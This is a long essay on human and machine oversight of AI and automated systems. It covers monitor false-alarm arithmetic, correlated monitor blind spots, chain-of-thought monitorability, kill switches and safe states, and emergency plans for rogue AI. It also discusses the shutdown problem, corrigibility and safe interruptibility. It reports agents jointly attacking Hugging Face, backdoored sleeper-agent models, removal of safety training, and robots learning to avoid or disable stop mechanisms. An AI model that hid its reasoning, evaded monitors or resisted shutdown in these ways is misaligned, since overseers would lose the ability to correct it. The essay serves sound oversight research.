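Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that evidence of this kind should change policy. Green (2021) surveyed about forty policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Worse, in his view, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. A public agency can buy a doubtful system, assign an official to review its output and claim that the system is safe. When the system harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the official. The Tempe crash fits this pattern well, although Uber was a private company and the operator's own conduct was poor.

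Green proposes overseeing the institution first. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and would need empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with the public's approval.

Others think that better design can make human oversight work. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the hiring and lending experiment, calls for an integrated system that combines fairer software, training, clear rules for overriding and continuous monitoring of results. Uber's changes after Tempe were of this kind. Its cameras and second operators gave drivers a reason to pay attention, which training had not done.

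These replies accept most of Green's diagnosis, and nobody defends naming a reviewer and doing nothing more. The disagreement is about what should happen if oversight fails a test. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, while those who favour better design would probably change the training or the screen and try again. Repeated attempts are reasonable for a program that sorts library books but harder to defend for one that decides who loses a benefit, because each failed attempt harms people.

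Both sides could accept the demand in the title of *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. An employer can test overseers by secretly adding cases with a known fault to their work and counting how many they catch. Airports already do something similar with X-ray machines that sometimes add the image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether she noticed it. The method also makes faults less rare, which helps keep people alert.

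*Better together*, an article on the EU's AI law, points to another weakness in Green's case: people may want human oversight for reasons other than catching errors. It treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside the absence of bias. A woman who has been refused a loan may want to explain her circumstances to somebody who can understand them, even if the bank's employees make no fewer mistakes than its software. This is a good argument for giving her a hearing, but a hearing does not help much if the employee has only four minutes and cannot change the decision.

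Green's remedy of democratic review is also limited. It lets a city decide whether to have delivery robots, but it cannot stop a robot that is about to roll into the road, so a person or another system still has to watch the robots as they operate.

### Ten thousand alarms

Green made a more practical objection in February 2025, when the Financial Times asked him about human review of the systems that ban Gmail accounts. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that the overseers "are on a tight schedule — they have many cases to review".

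Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An automatic monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Both figures sound good. The monitor produces:

- 95 true alarms (95 per cent of 100)
- 9,999 false alarms (1 per cent of 999,900)

Reviewers therefore receive 10,094 alarms. At one minute each, checking them takes about 168 hours. The chance that any given alarm is real is

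95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

so a reviewer sees about 105 false alarms for each true one. The false alarms dominate because harmless actions are so much more common. A better catch rate barely changes this, while a lower false alarm rate changes it a great deal:

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 168 hours |
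| catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 168 hours |
| catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 18 hours |
| catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 68 hours |

The last row uses rates that Anthropic reported in March 2026 for the automatic mode of Claude Code, in which a model decides whether an action may go ahead. The catch rate comes from only a few dozen real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

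If the million actions take place in one day, the company in the original example needs 21 people to spend eight hours each reading alarms. The monitor greatly reduces the work, since checking every action without it would take more than 2,000 people, but human review is still not easy.

One minute per alarm is also optimistic. A reviewer who has to find out what a command would do to a database may need twenty minutes. She will also have learned that about 99 alarms in 100 are false, and that the quickest way to clear her queue is to dismiss them all. If she dismisses one true alarm in five, she will catch only 76 of the 95 harmful actions that the monitor flagged.

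Delay is also a problem. If the firm has only one reviewer, she will take more than four weeks to reach the last alarm. If the agents wait for her answer, 9,999 harmless tasks are held up, but if they carry on, she will often read about damage that has already happened. The sensible compromise is to make agents wait only before irreversible actions and to review the rest later.

Uber faced the same problem in a more extreme form. A car that braked hard at every doubtful object would have endangered the traffic behind it. Uber suppressed the response for a second, which reduced false alarms but made a true alarm come too late.

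### Why machines would supervise machines

The Conference's phrase "or other trustworthy AI systems" entered the text in December 2016. It seems less strange given that people are too slow to handle some decisions and there aren't enough people to handle others. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and one person spending a minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents for much of their reading.

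A supervising system need not be very intelligent. The Conference suggested additional control devices, such as automatic braking, under its principle of safety. The car in Tempe had a system, fitted by Volvo, that could detect pedestrians and brake by itself. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's system on.

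The Conference did not define "trustworthy", but Volvo's braking system suggests some of what the word should mean. Testers had measured how well the system worked at known speeds and against known obstacles. A company other than Uber had built it, so it was less likely to share the mistakes of Uber's software. It had one simple task and did not depend on Uber's system to identify the object ahead. A supervising AI also needs protection against being persuaded, misled or switched off by the system it watches. People must be able to check the supervising AI's record and overrule it, or they will have handed over control as well as the work of watching.

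A supervisor can be trusted only to catch particular kinds of problems. A monitor that reliably detects when a delivery robot drives too fast may be useless for detecting that the robot has started to avoid the staff who carry the stop remote. Firms also have to use the monitors they own, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

People can supervise a supervising AI without watching everything it watches, so in practice the chain of supervisors can be short rather than endless. They can inspect a random sample of its decisions, including some actions it did not flag, because the flagged actions alone would show them its false alarms but not its misses. They can also test it with planted faults.

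### Two monitors with the same blind spot

A natural response to an imperfect monitor is to add another. Suppose each of two monitors misses 5 per cent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same action in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 per cent of cases. If they always fail together, they will both miss 5 per cent, and the company has paid for a second monitor that adds nothing. Out of 10,000 harmful actions, 25 get through in the first case and 500 in the second.

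Real monitors probably lie somewhere in between. If p is the share that each monitor misses and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5 per cent and r at 0.1, this is about 0.7 per cent, nearly three times the figure for independent monitors. With r at 0.5, it is about 2.6 per cent. So a modest tendency for the monitors to make the same mistakes removes most of the benefit.

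AI monitors can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Two models may have learned from much the same text, or one may be a copy of the other with different instructions. Developers may have trained both on the same examples of misbehaviour, so neither recognises kinds missing from those examples. Both may also receive the same false information. If a cleaning robot's camera is covered, every monitor that relies on its pictures will detect no mess.

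A large number of AI systems is poor evidence that one of them will object. In OpenAI's evaluation, hundreds of agents that could read one another's messages joined the same attack. People have a milder version of this problem, since two operators in one car can distract each other or each assume that the other is watching.

Independence also matters for false alarms. If reviewers look at an action when either monitor flags it, two independent monitors that each wrongly flag 1 per cent will produce almost 20,000 false alarms in the earlier example. If reviewers look only when both monitors flag an action, the number falls to about 100, but the monitors catch only about 90 of the 100 harmful actions. Review would then take about three hours instead of 168. Many firms would find that trade attractive, and it probably is for mistakes they can reverse. But if the two monitors always make the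 same errors, both rules give the same result as a single monitor.

A company can estimate the correlation by giving both monitors the same harmful examples and counting how many both miss. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, it would need about 1,200 examples, none of them missed by both, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.25 per cent get past both. The examples also have to resemble the harm the company will meet later, which it cannot fully predict.

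### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer or act, which gives the people or models monitoring them a source of information that the operator in Tempe lacked. A monitor may learn from this text that an agent intends to break a rule before the agent does so. The researchers who trained models against covert actions in 2025 could tell that the models sometimes recognised a test, largely because the models mentioned it in their written reasoning.

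Developers call the usefulness of this text for supervision its monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by researchers from several leading companies and institutes, described it as a new but fragile opportunity. It is fragile because nothing guarantees that the written reasoning is a complete account of how a model reached its answer. In tests that Anthropic published that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used hints to answer questions, but mentioned them in its reasoning in only about a quarter of those cases.

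*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, which OpenAI and outside researchers published in March 2026, tested whether models can shape their reasoning when instructed to, for example by avoiding certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this in 2.7 per cent of cases, although it followed such instructions in its final answers 61.9 per cent of the time. This is good news for supervision, because a model that cannot control its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to disguise it. But the test did not measure whether models intend to disguise their reasoning, and larger models tended to do better at it.

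If a developer rewards a model partly for what its reasoning looks like, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the process that assigns rewards. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to do so in about 8 per cent of one type of training episode for Claude Mythos Preview, because of a technical error that had also affected two earlier models. Anthropic could not be sure how much the error had changed the models' reasoning.

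OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that written reasoning was still quite revealing in July. But OpenAI made that estimate itself, after the event, when it knew what to look for, and the estimate covers only one generation of models. Monitorability can change with each round of training, so a developer that depends on it should measure again, before each release, how much misbehaviour its monitors catch with and without the reasoning.

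## Shutting down, disconnecting and repairing a system

The Conference toward AI Network Society listed shutdown, disconnection and repair as ways for a supervisor to act on a system that is going wrong. How well these work depends largely on how long they take.

### Adding up the delays

For example, a stop command might take forty seconds to reach a delivery robot that has turned onto a cycle path and is driving along it at 1.5 metres per second.

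1. Detection: the operator notices after 5 seconds.
2. Decision: she takes 3 seconds to make up her mind to stop it.
3. Command: the signal takes 40 seconds to reach the robot.
4. Safe state: the robot takes 1 second to brake.

If a system does harm at a steady rate, then

harm before the stop ≈ rate of harm × (detection + decision + command + time to reach a safe state)

The robot stays on the path for 49 seconds and covers about 74 metres. Brakes that work twice as fast would cut that distance by less than a metre, while a radio link that delivers the command in one second would cut it by nearly 60 metres. A developer should therefore measure all four delays before paying to shorten any of them.

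The formula underestimates the harm when the rate of harm grows. Suppose a faulty program copies itself, so that the rate doubles every ten minutes. After 45 minutes it has done about seven times as much harm as it would have at its starting rate. About half of that harm occurred in the last ten minutes, so stopping the program ten minutes sooner would have prevented it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

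On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, lost control of the software that sent its share orders to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated and gave a detailed account in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight had written new code for its order router, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused the marker that once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying that marker activated it again. Power Peg used to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that made it stop and did not retest the function. The eighth server therefore kept trading long after customers had received their shares.

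From 212 small customer orders, the router sent out millions of orders and traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million:

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10 million per minute

Knight had trouble with every delay in the formula. It could have detected the fault before the market opened at 9:30, because from 8:01 an internal system sent its staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account but could not quickly identify the source. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

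The decision was slow because Knight had no procedure for halting the router or for responding to such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. They then tried to repair the system by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but this made the old function run on those as well and increased the rate of harm.

The $10 million a minute is only an average. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, so its loss depended on the prices at which it could close those positions. Stopping in half the time would not necessarily have halved the loss. Still, at the average rate, two minutes of hesitation cost more than the $12 million that Knight later agreed to pay to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first case under its market access rule.

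An automatic limit would probably have helped most. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight was adding an average of about $2.5 million of positions every second, so it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Other trades also went through the account, so such a low limit might have stopped legitimate trading, but even a limit a hundred times higher would have taken effect in under a minute and a half. Knight knew how to build such controls, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically after a set loss.

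The router did not learn from data, so the Japanese guidelines would not have covered it. With a learning system, Knight's staff would probably have needed even longer to find the cause, which is a good reason to stop such a system before diagnosing it.

### The kill function in European markets

Trading is one field where lawmakers require an emergency stop. The European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) three months after the Takamatsu meeting. The regulation requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", meaning that they must be able to "cancel immediately" any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues.

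The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff did not have this kind of information when they looked at the account and could not find the source.

In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority told a trader that a firm with several trading systems may combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders at once. This is a sensible way to write a requirement for control, because it specifies the result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it.

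Other articles of the regulation deal with the delays. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off without waiting for a human decision, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Compliance staff must always be in contact with somebody who can use the kill function. Firms must test their arrangements every year, including with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

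The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a kill function of their own. They must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member requests it and is technically unable to cancel them itself. Stopping the orders therefore does not depend entirely on the member whose software has failed.

The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders. It would have kept Knight from trading further, but it could not have reversed four million completed trades.

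The Japanese guidelines contain no figure as exact as five seconds. The Commission had an easier subject, because an order has a standard format and an owner, and everyone agrees on what it means to cancel one. The Conference was writing for cranes, chatbots and music recommenders, and could not have chosen one number for all of them. It did expect separate discussions about guidelines for particular fields, and such numbers belong in those guidelines.

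### When stopping is not safe

Switching a system off can do more harm than leaving it on. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a pile-up, and a ventilator that stops may kill the patient. Similarly, a delivery robot should not stop on a tram line.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 8200, defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Every other state is unsafe, including any state whose consequences are uncertain. The safe state may be stopped on the hard shoulder with the warning lights on for the car, and a simple fixed breathing rhythm with a loud alarm for the ventilator. The trading regulation similarly requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market.

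A safe state is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the situation. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software wrongly classed the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, and it dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was.

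A common alternative is to hand control to a person, which takes time. If a driver needs eight seconds to put down her phone and understand the road, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 240 metres in that time. TS 8200 counts time, space, energy and materials as costs of control, along with side effects on the surroundings. It also warns of uncertainty during a transfer. The driver may not know whether the car is still steering, and the car may be unable to detect whether she is ready. If both steer, or neither does, the handover can be more dangerous than the fault that led to it.

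ISO 26262, a standard for car makers, defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through people's timely reactions. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) object in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that this assumes a driver. They would instead count the vehicle's own ability to fall back to a safe condition, along with how well other people can predict what the vehicle will do.

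The proposal suits a lorry with nobody on board, though several of its authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that would benefit from it. It also changes the meaning of "controllability". A lorry that always reaches the hard shoulder by itself would score well even if nobody could make it stop. Reaching the hard shoulder unaided may be an excellent safety feature, but it isn't control by people. The older definition also has an odd consequence. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, includes people near the vehicle among the "persons involved", so a robot could count as more controllable because pedestrians can move out of its way.

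### What ISO and IEC expect of a controllable system

TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989, the ISO and IEC vocabulary for AI. Controllability is the property of an AI system that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in its functioning. The "other external agent" resembles Japan's "other trustworthy AI systems", without the word "trustworthy". TS 8200 adds that whoever intervenes must be authorised, which excludes a thief who has the remote control.

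The vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022) also defines autonomy strictly, as a system's ability to change its own goal or intended area of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Most machines that people call autonomous, including the delivery robot, are only automated under this definition.

According to ISO/IEC, a system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- It can show its state to the controller well enough for her to control it.
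- It can accept and carry out her instructions, and these change its state.

The first condition, that the operator can observe the system, is what control engineers call observability. A robot with a frozen camera feed fails this condition even if its stop switch works. A robot that streams clear video but ignores its operator's commands fails the second. A system that can no longer receive or execute instructions, for example because its connection has broken, is in an "out of control state", even if it is not resisting its operator.

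The specification recommends that designers give a system distinct states that are meaningful for its purpose and last long enough to test. Qualified people should be able to observe these states, and defined operations should be able to produce them. This is easy for the robot, whose states might be driving, waiting, manual control and halted. A test would put the robot into each state, send it every command, and record what happened and how long it took.

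A language model that carries out tasks on the internet is harder to describe. An engineer can define useful states for it, "running", "waiting for approval" and "stopped". But "running" covers both booking a hotel and guessing somebody's password, and the operator mainly needs to tell those two apart. The specification has separate requirements for systems that keep learning, whose states may change in meaning over time.

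Speed also matters. A related ISO standard, which arc42's *Intervenability* summarises, covers an operator's ability to intervene "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard", so a stop that works only after the harm has occurred would not count.

An engineer can turn TS 8200 into a list of tests, which is a great advantage over the 2017 guidelines. But its use is voluntary, and it deliberately leaves open who should be in charge.

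### Shutting down many copies

A company that offers an AI model as a service may be running thousands of copies. It owns or rents the servers, so it can in principle stop every copy if it knows where they all are. If it runs 10,000 agents and its stop command reaches each with a probability of 99.9 per cent, an average of ten will keep running. If the failures are independent, the chance of stopping every agent at the first attempt is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. The company therefore needs a way to count the agents still running and a cruder method, such as cutting the power, to stop them.

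Stopping a model's conversation may leave its work running, because an agent can start programs, schedule tasks for the following week or pass a job to other agents. Under the criteria in *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, the system must refuse to continue, and the stop must also prevent it from continuing through tool calls or delegation. Whether the system tries to avoid the stop is a separate design problem.

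Dependence on a system makes it harder to decide to shut it down. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, but brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users protested. Those users had mostly lost something they liked, whereas patients could die if a hospital switched off a model it uses to sort emergency calls. The hospital's managers would rightly hesitate, and any harm the model was causing would continue in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists dependence among the factors that determine whether people can intervene, along with whether they can locate the source of the problem, have the authority to act and can isolate the part concerned. The paper writes this as a mathematical function but does not specify its form, so it is useful as a checklist rather than as a formula.

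The practical remedy is to keep an alternative ready. If the hospital can go back to its staff and a paper protocol within minutes, its managers can reasonably stop the model when they only suspect a problem. The staff will need to practise, because people lose skills they no longer use.

### Disconnecting a system that works through the internet

Disconnecting a system from its network can take away the operator's control. When a delivery robot loses its connection, its operator loses the remote stop and the camera feed, and the robot enters what TS 8200 calls the out of control state. Disconnection is safe only if the maker has programmed the robot to bring itself to a safe state when the signal disappears.

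Disconnecting an agent does not undo its effects on other people's computers. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, notes that no local control can reverse a sent message or a published file, so it recommends approval before such actions. If OpenAI had disconnected its test environment from the internet during the attack on Hugging Face, the agents could not have sent new commands, but their code on Hugging Face's servers might have kept running, and the credentials they had obtained would still have been valid. Hugging Face would have had to remove the code and cancel the credentials itself, and for several days it did not know whom to ask about them.

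People need to be able to cut an agent off at more than one point. Its operator can block its network traffic, and the companies whose services it uses can cancel its passwords and keys, much as a trading venue can cancel a broker's orders. Giving each agent its own short-lived credentials makes this much easier, because a key that expires after an hour limits the damage even if nobody notices a problem.

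### Repairing a model

The quickest repair is usually to go back to an earlier version. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users so much that it praised bad ideas. The rollout was complete on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day to do while keeping the service stable. The rollback worked, but OpenAI had taken a weekend to detect the problem and decide what to do, and people were relying on the model's advice during that time.

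Restoring an earlier version of a system helps only if that version doesn't have the fault. Otherwise developers usually retrain the model, which may hide a behaviour without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The usual methods of safety training did not reliably remove the harmful behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against examples of it, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they appeared repaired in most tests but still had the fault.

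The experiment means that good behaviour after retraining is weak evidence of a successful repair, particularly if the testers don't know what triggers the bad behaviour. It doesn't measure how often such faults arise by themselves, because the researchers planted this one. A repair may also break something else. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC report, warns that continuous improvement moves a system away from the behaviour that engineers have rigorously tested. Knight's untested repair made its problem worse the same morning. A developer should keep the system stopped, or limited to harmless tasks, until somebody has tested the repaired version.

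### Published weights cannot be recalled

All three countermeasures depend on the developer's control of the system. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download and copy the weights and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't shut down the model on those computers, disconnect them or force their owners to install a repaired version.

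A developer that releases a model's weights mostly doesn't know who has them, so it can't notify every holder of a fault the way a car maker can write to owners about faulty brakes. It can delete the files from its own page, but others will already have passed them on. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network.

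Users can also undo the developer's precautions. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Researchers have since tried to make the repair before a model is released. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted considerable efforts to teach them the subject afterwards. The models could still use such information when somebody supplied it in a question. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which knowledge is dangerous, and it can't be used against a general tendency to cheat because there is no specific text to filter out.

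Once a model's weights are published, nobody can shut down every copy, but people who run their own copy gain more control over it. A hospital, for example, can stop its copy, inspect it and refuse an update, and no foreign company can switch it off. This is roughly what Chinese officials mean by "independent and controllable".

Giving up the ability to recall a model by publishing its weights is reasonable when the model can do only modest harm, and small models give researchers something to study. It is a bad choice when a single misused copy could do serious damage. The 2017 guidelines handle this poorly because they make allowance for the limits of a technology, whereas a developer who publishes weights chooses to make recall impossible. The developer can still withdraw the model before publication, so that is the time to consider recall, for example by first offering the model as a service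 for some months.

### Plans for an emergency

If a system escapes its developer's control, the developer's own stop switch may be useless, and other companies and governments will have to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the European branch of the American research organisation RAND, is among the first detailed studies of how to do so. It divides the task into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, and recommends that governments and developers agree in advance on which warning signs matter, whom to inform and what to do. These three parts correspond closely to the delays in the formula, with escalation matching the decision delay of an organisation that first has to find out who may decide.

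*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, also at RAND, examines three responses to an AI that has already spread around the world: nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computers. None looked likely to work well, and the first two would also cut off hospitals, food deliveries and the people trying to organise a response. The scenario is speculative, but the conclusion is useful even to those who doubt it, because it means nearly all the value lies in acting early.

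*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, accordingly concentrates on limiting, before an accident, where people deploy a system, which tools it can reach and what it may do. These limits reduce the rate of harm, so they help even when every delay is long. They also make the system less useful, so companies competing for customers will be tempted to relax them.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and sets out what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work altogether, such as knowing where the advanced chips are. This capability would be valuable in an emergency, but it would also give whoever held it great power over everyone else's computers. The Asilomar participants had this danger in mind when they wrote about subversion. The rules on who may use the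 capability therefore matter as much as the technology.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, adds that responders have to know which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. If an agent has already published stolen data, stopping it will not make the data secret again, and the responders' first job may be to warn the people affected.

OpenAI's thirty-minute rule for severe alerts is one of the few arrangements that limit the decision delay. It covers only one company, and Hugging Face would still not have known whom to call. The most useful addition might be a telephone number answered even at night by someone with the authority to stop the agents. European trading firms already have to test their equivalent, including out of hours. AI companies could do the same by having an outsider phone in an invented incident and timing how long it takes until the last copy stops.

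## Designing a system that accepts being shut down

The Japanese guidelines leave out the possibility that a system might have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, as the delivery robot does once it has learned to avoid staff who carry the stop remote. By July 2017, a small group of researchers had published three proposals for removing that reason.

### Why staying on pays

Suppose the robot's program scores one point per delivery and expects 20 deliveries today. There is a 10 per cent chance that staff will stop the robot before the first one. A detour would keep it away from them but cost half a delivery. The expected scores are:

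- without the detour: 0.9 × 20 = 18
- with the detour: 20 − 0.5 = 19.5

A program that picks the higher score takes the detour, and it needs no survival instinct to do so. When researchers write that a system "prefers" an option, they mean only that its program selects it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summed up the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that many of these papers repeat.

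A system can act on this reason only if it can affect its own shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero has no information about its off switch and cannot interfere with it, so its goals don't affect whether people can stop it. But a robot on a pavement can move away from people, and an agent on the internet may be able to copy itself to another server.

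Alexander Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on keeps three others possible. If a system's goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals tells us little about how a particular system will behave. The objection is fair, because developers do not pick goals at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that these may outweigh the benefit of staying on. For example, a penalty of 2 points for avoiding staff would reduce the value of the detour to 17.5, and the robot would stay within their reach.

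But a penalty discourages only the behaviour that its designer thought to describe. The robot could keep all its points and still escape the stop command by choosing streets with poor radio reception. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) therefore rejects penalties as a general solution. It compares them to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. The paper's aim is a system with no reason to look for a way round its controls.

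### Making a system indifferent to its button

Soares and colleagues' definition of a corrigible system includes at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

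"Corrigibility" tests its ideas on a simplified problem, a system with a shutdown button. The system acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its programmers have written one score for normal work, U_N, and another for shutting down properly, U_S.

The obvious design, which applies U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, works only if the two scores are carefully balanced. If a day's deliveries are worth 20 and a shutdown is worth 1, the robot gains by preventing a press. If a shutdown is worth 50 instead, the robot gains by causing a press, and it might damage something to alarm a human into pressing the button.

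Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, had already proposed a way to balance them. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. A very capable AI could take control of the detonator or of the person, so Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent. In Soares and colleagues' version, the robot receives a compensating term f whenever somebody presses the button:

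f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here a is the robot's first action and E is the expected value. If the robot expects 20 from a day's work and 1 from a shutdown, f is 19. It then expects 20 whether or not anybody presses the button, so it will not give up even a hundredth of a delivery to change the probability of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because f is fixed by then and the robot can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

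Unfortunately, the same term removes any reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe a system that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The delivery robot might similarly write software for a helper cart, and a stop function for the cart would take a little time to add:

| | Cart with a stop function | Cart without one |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 19.99 | 20 |
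| U_S if somebody presses | 1 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 18.99 | 1,020 |
| Total if somebody presses | 19.99 | 20 |

The robot builds the cart without a stop function. The programmers set a penalty of 1,000 for a cart that keeps going after someone presses the button, but the compensation cancels all of it, and would cancel a larger penalty too. Soares and colleagues proved that such a system will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour, because it acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button.

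The compensation also gives the robot a reason to press its own button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the compensation raises the robot's score after tails to 10. The robot now scores 10 either way, so it builds the arm. A delivery robot with the same design might arrange for somebody to stop it on every slow day.

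Soares and colleagues thought this second fault might be fixable if the robot calculated what would have happened had the button not been pressed, instead of what to expect given that it was not pressed. They considered the first fault harder to fix because the refund is central to how the method works. They concluded that no known solution yet met all their requirements.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

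A robot that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid its operators without calculating anything about an off button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot therefore averages 0.5 per trip outdoors and learns to stay inside, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

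Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not permanently change what it learns to do. Over time, it should come to choose the actions that would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Pressing a button interrupts a robot, for example, by temporarily replacing its choice of action with another, such as "stop" or "back away from the cliff". The button does not appear to the robot as part of its surroundings.

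Some learning methods already have this property. In Q-learning, a robot keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. After every step it moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses

reward + γ × (value of the next action the robot really takes)

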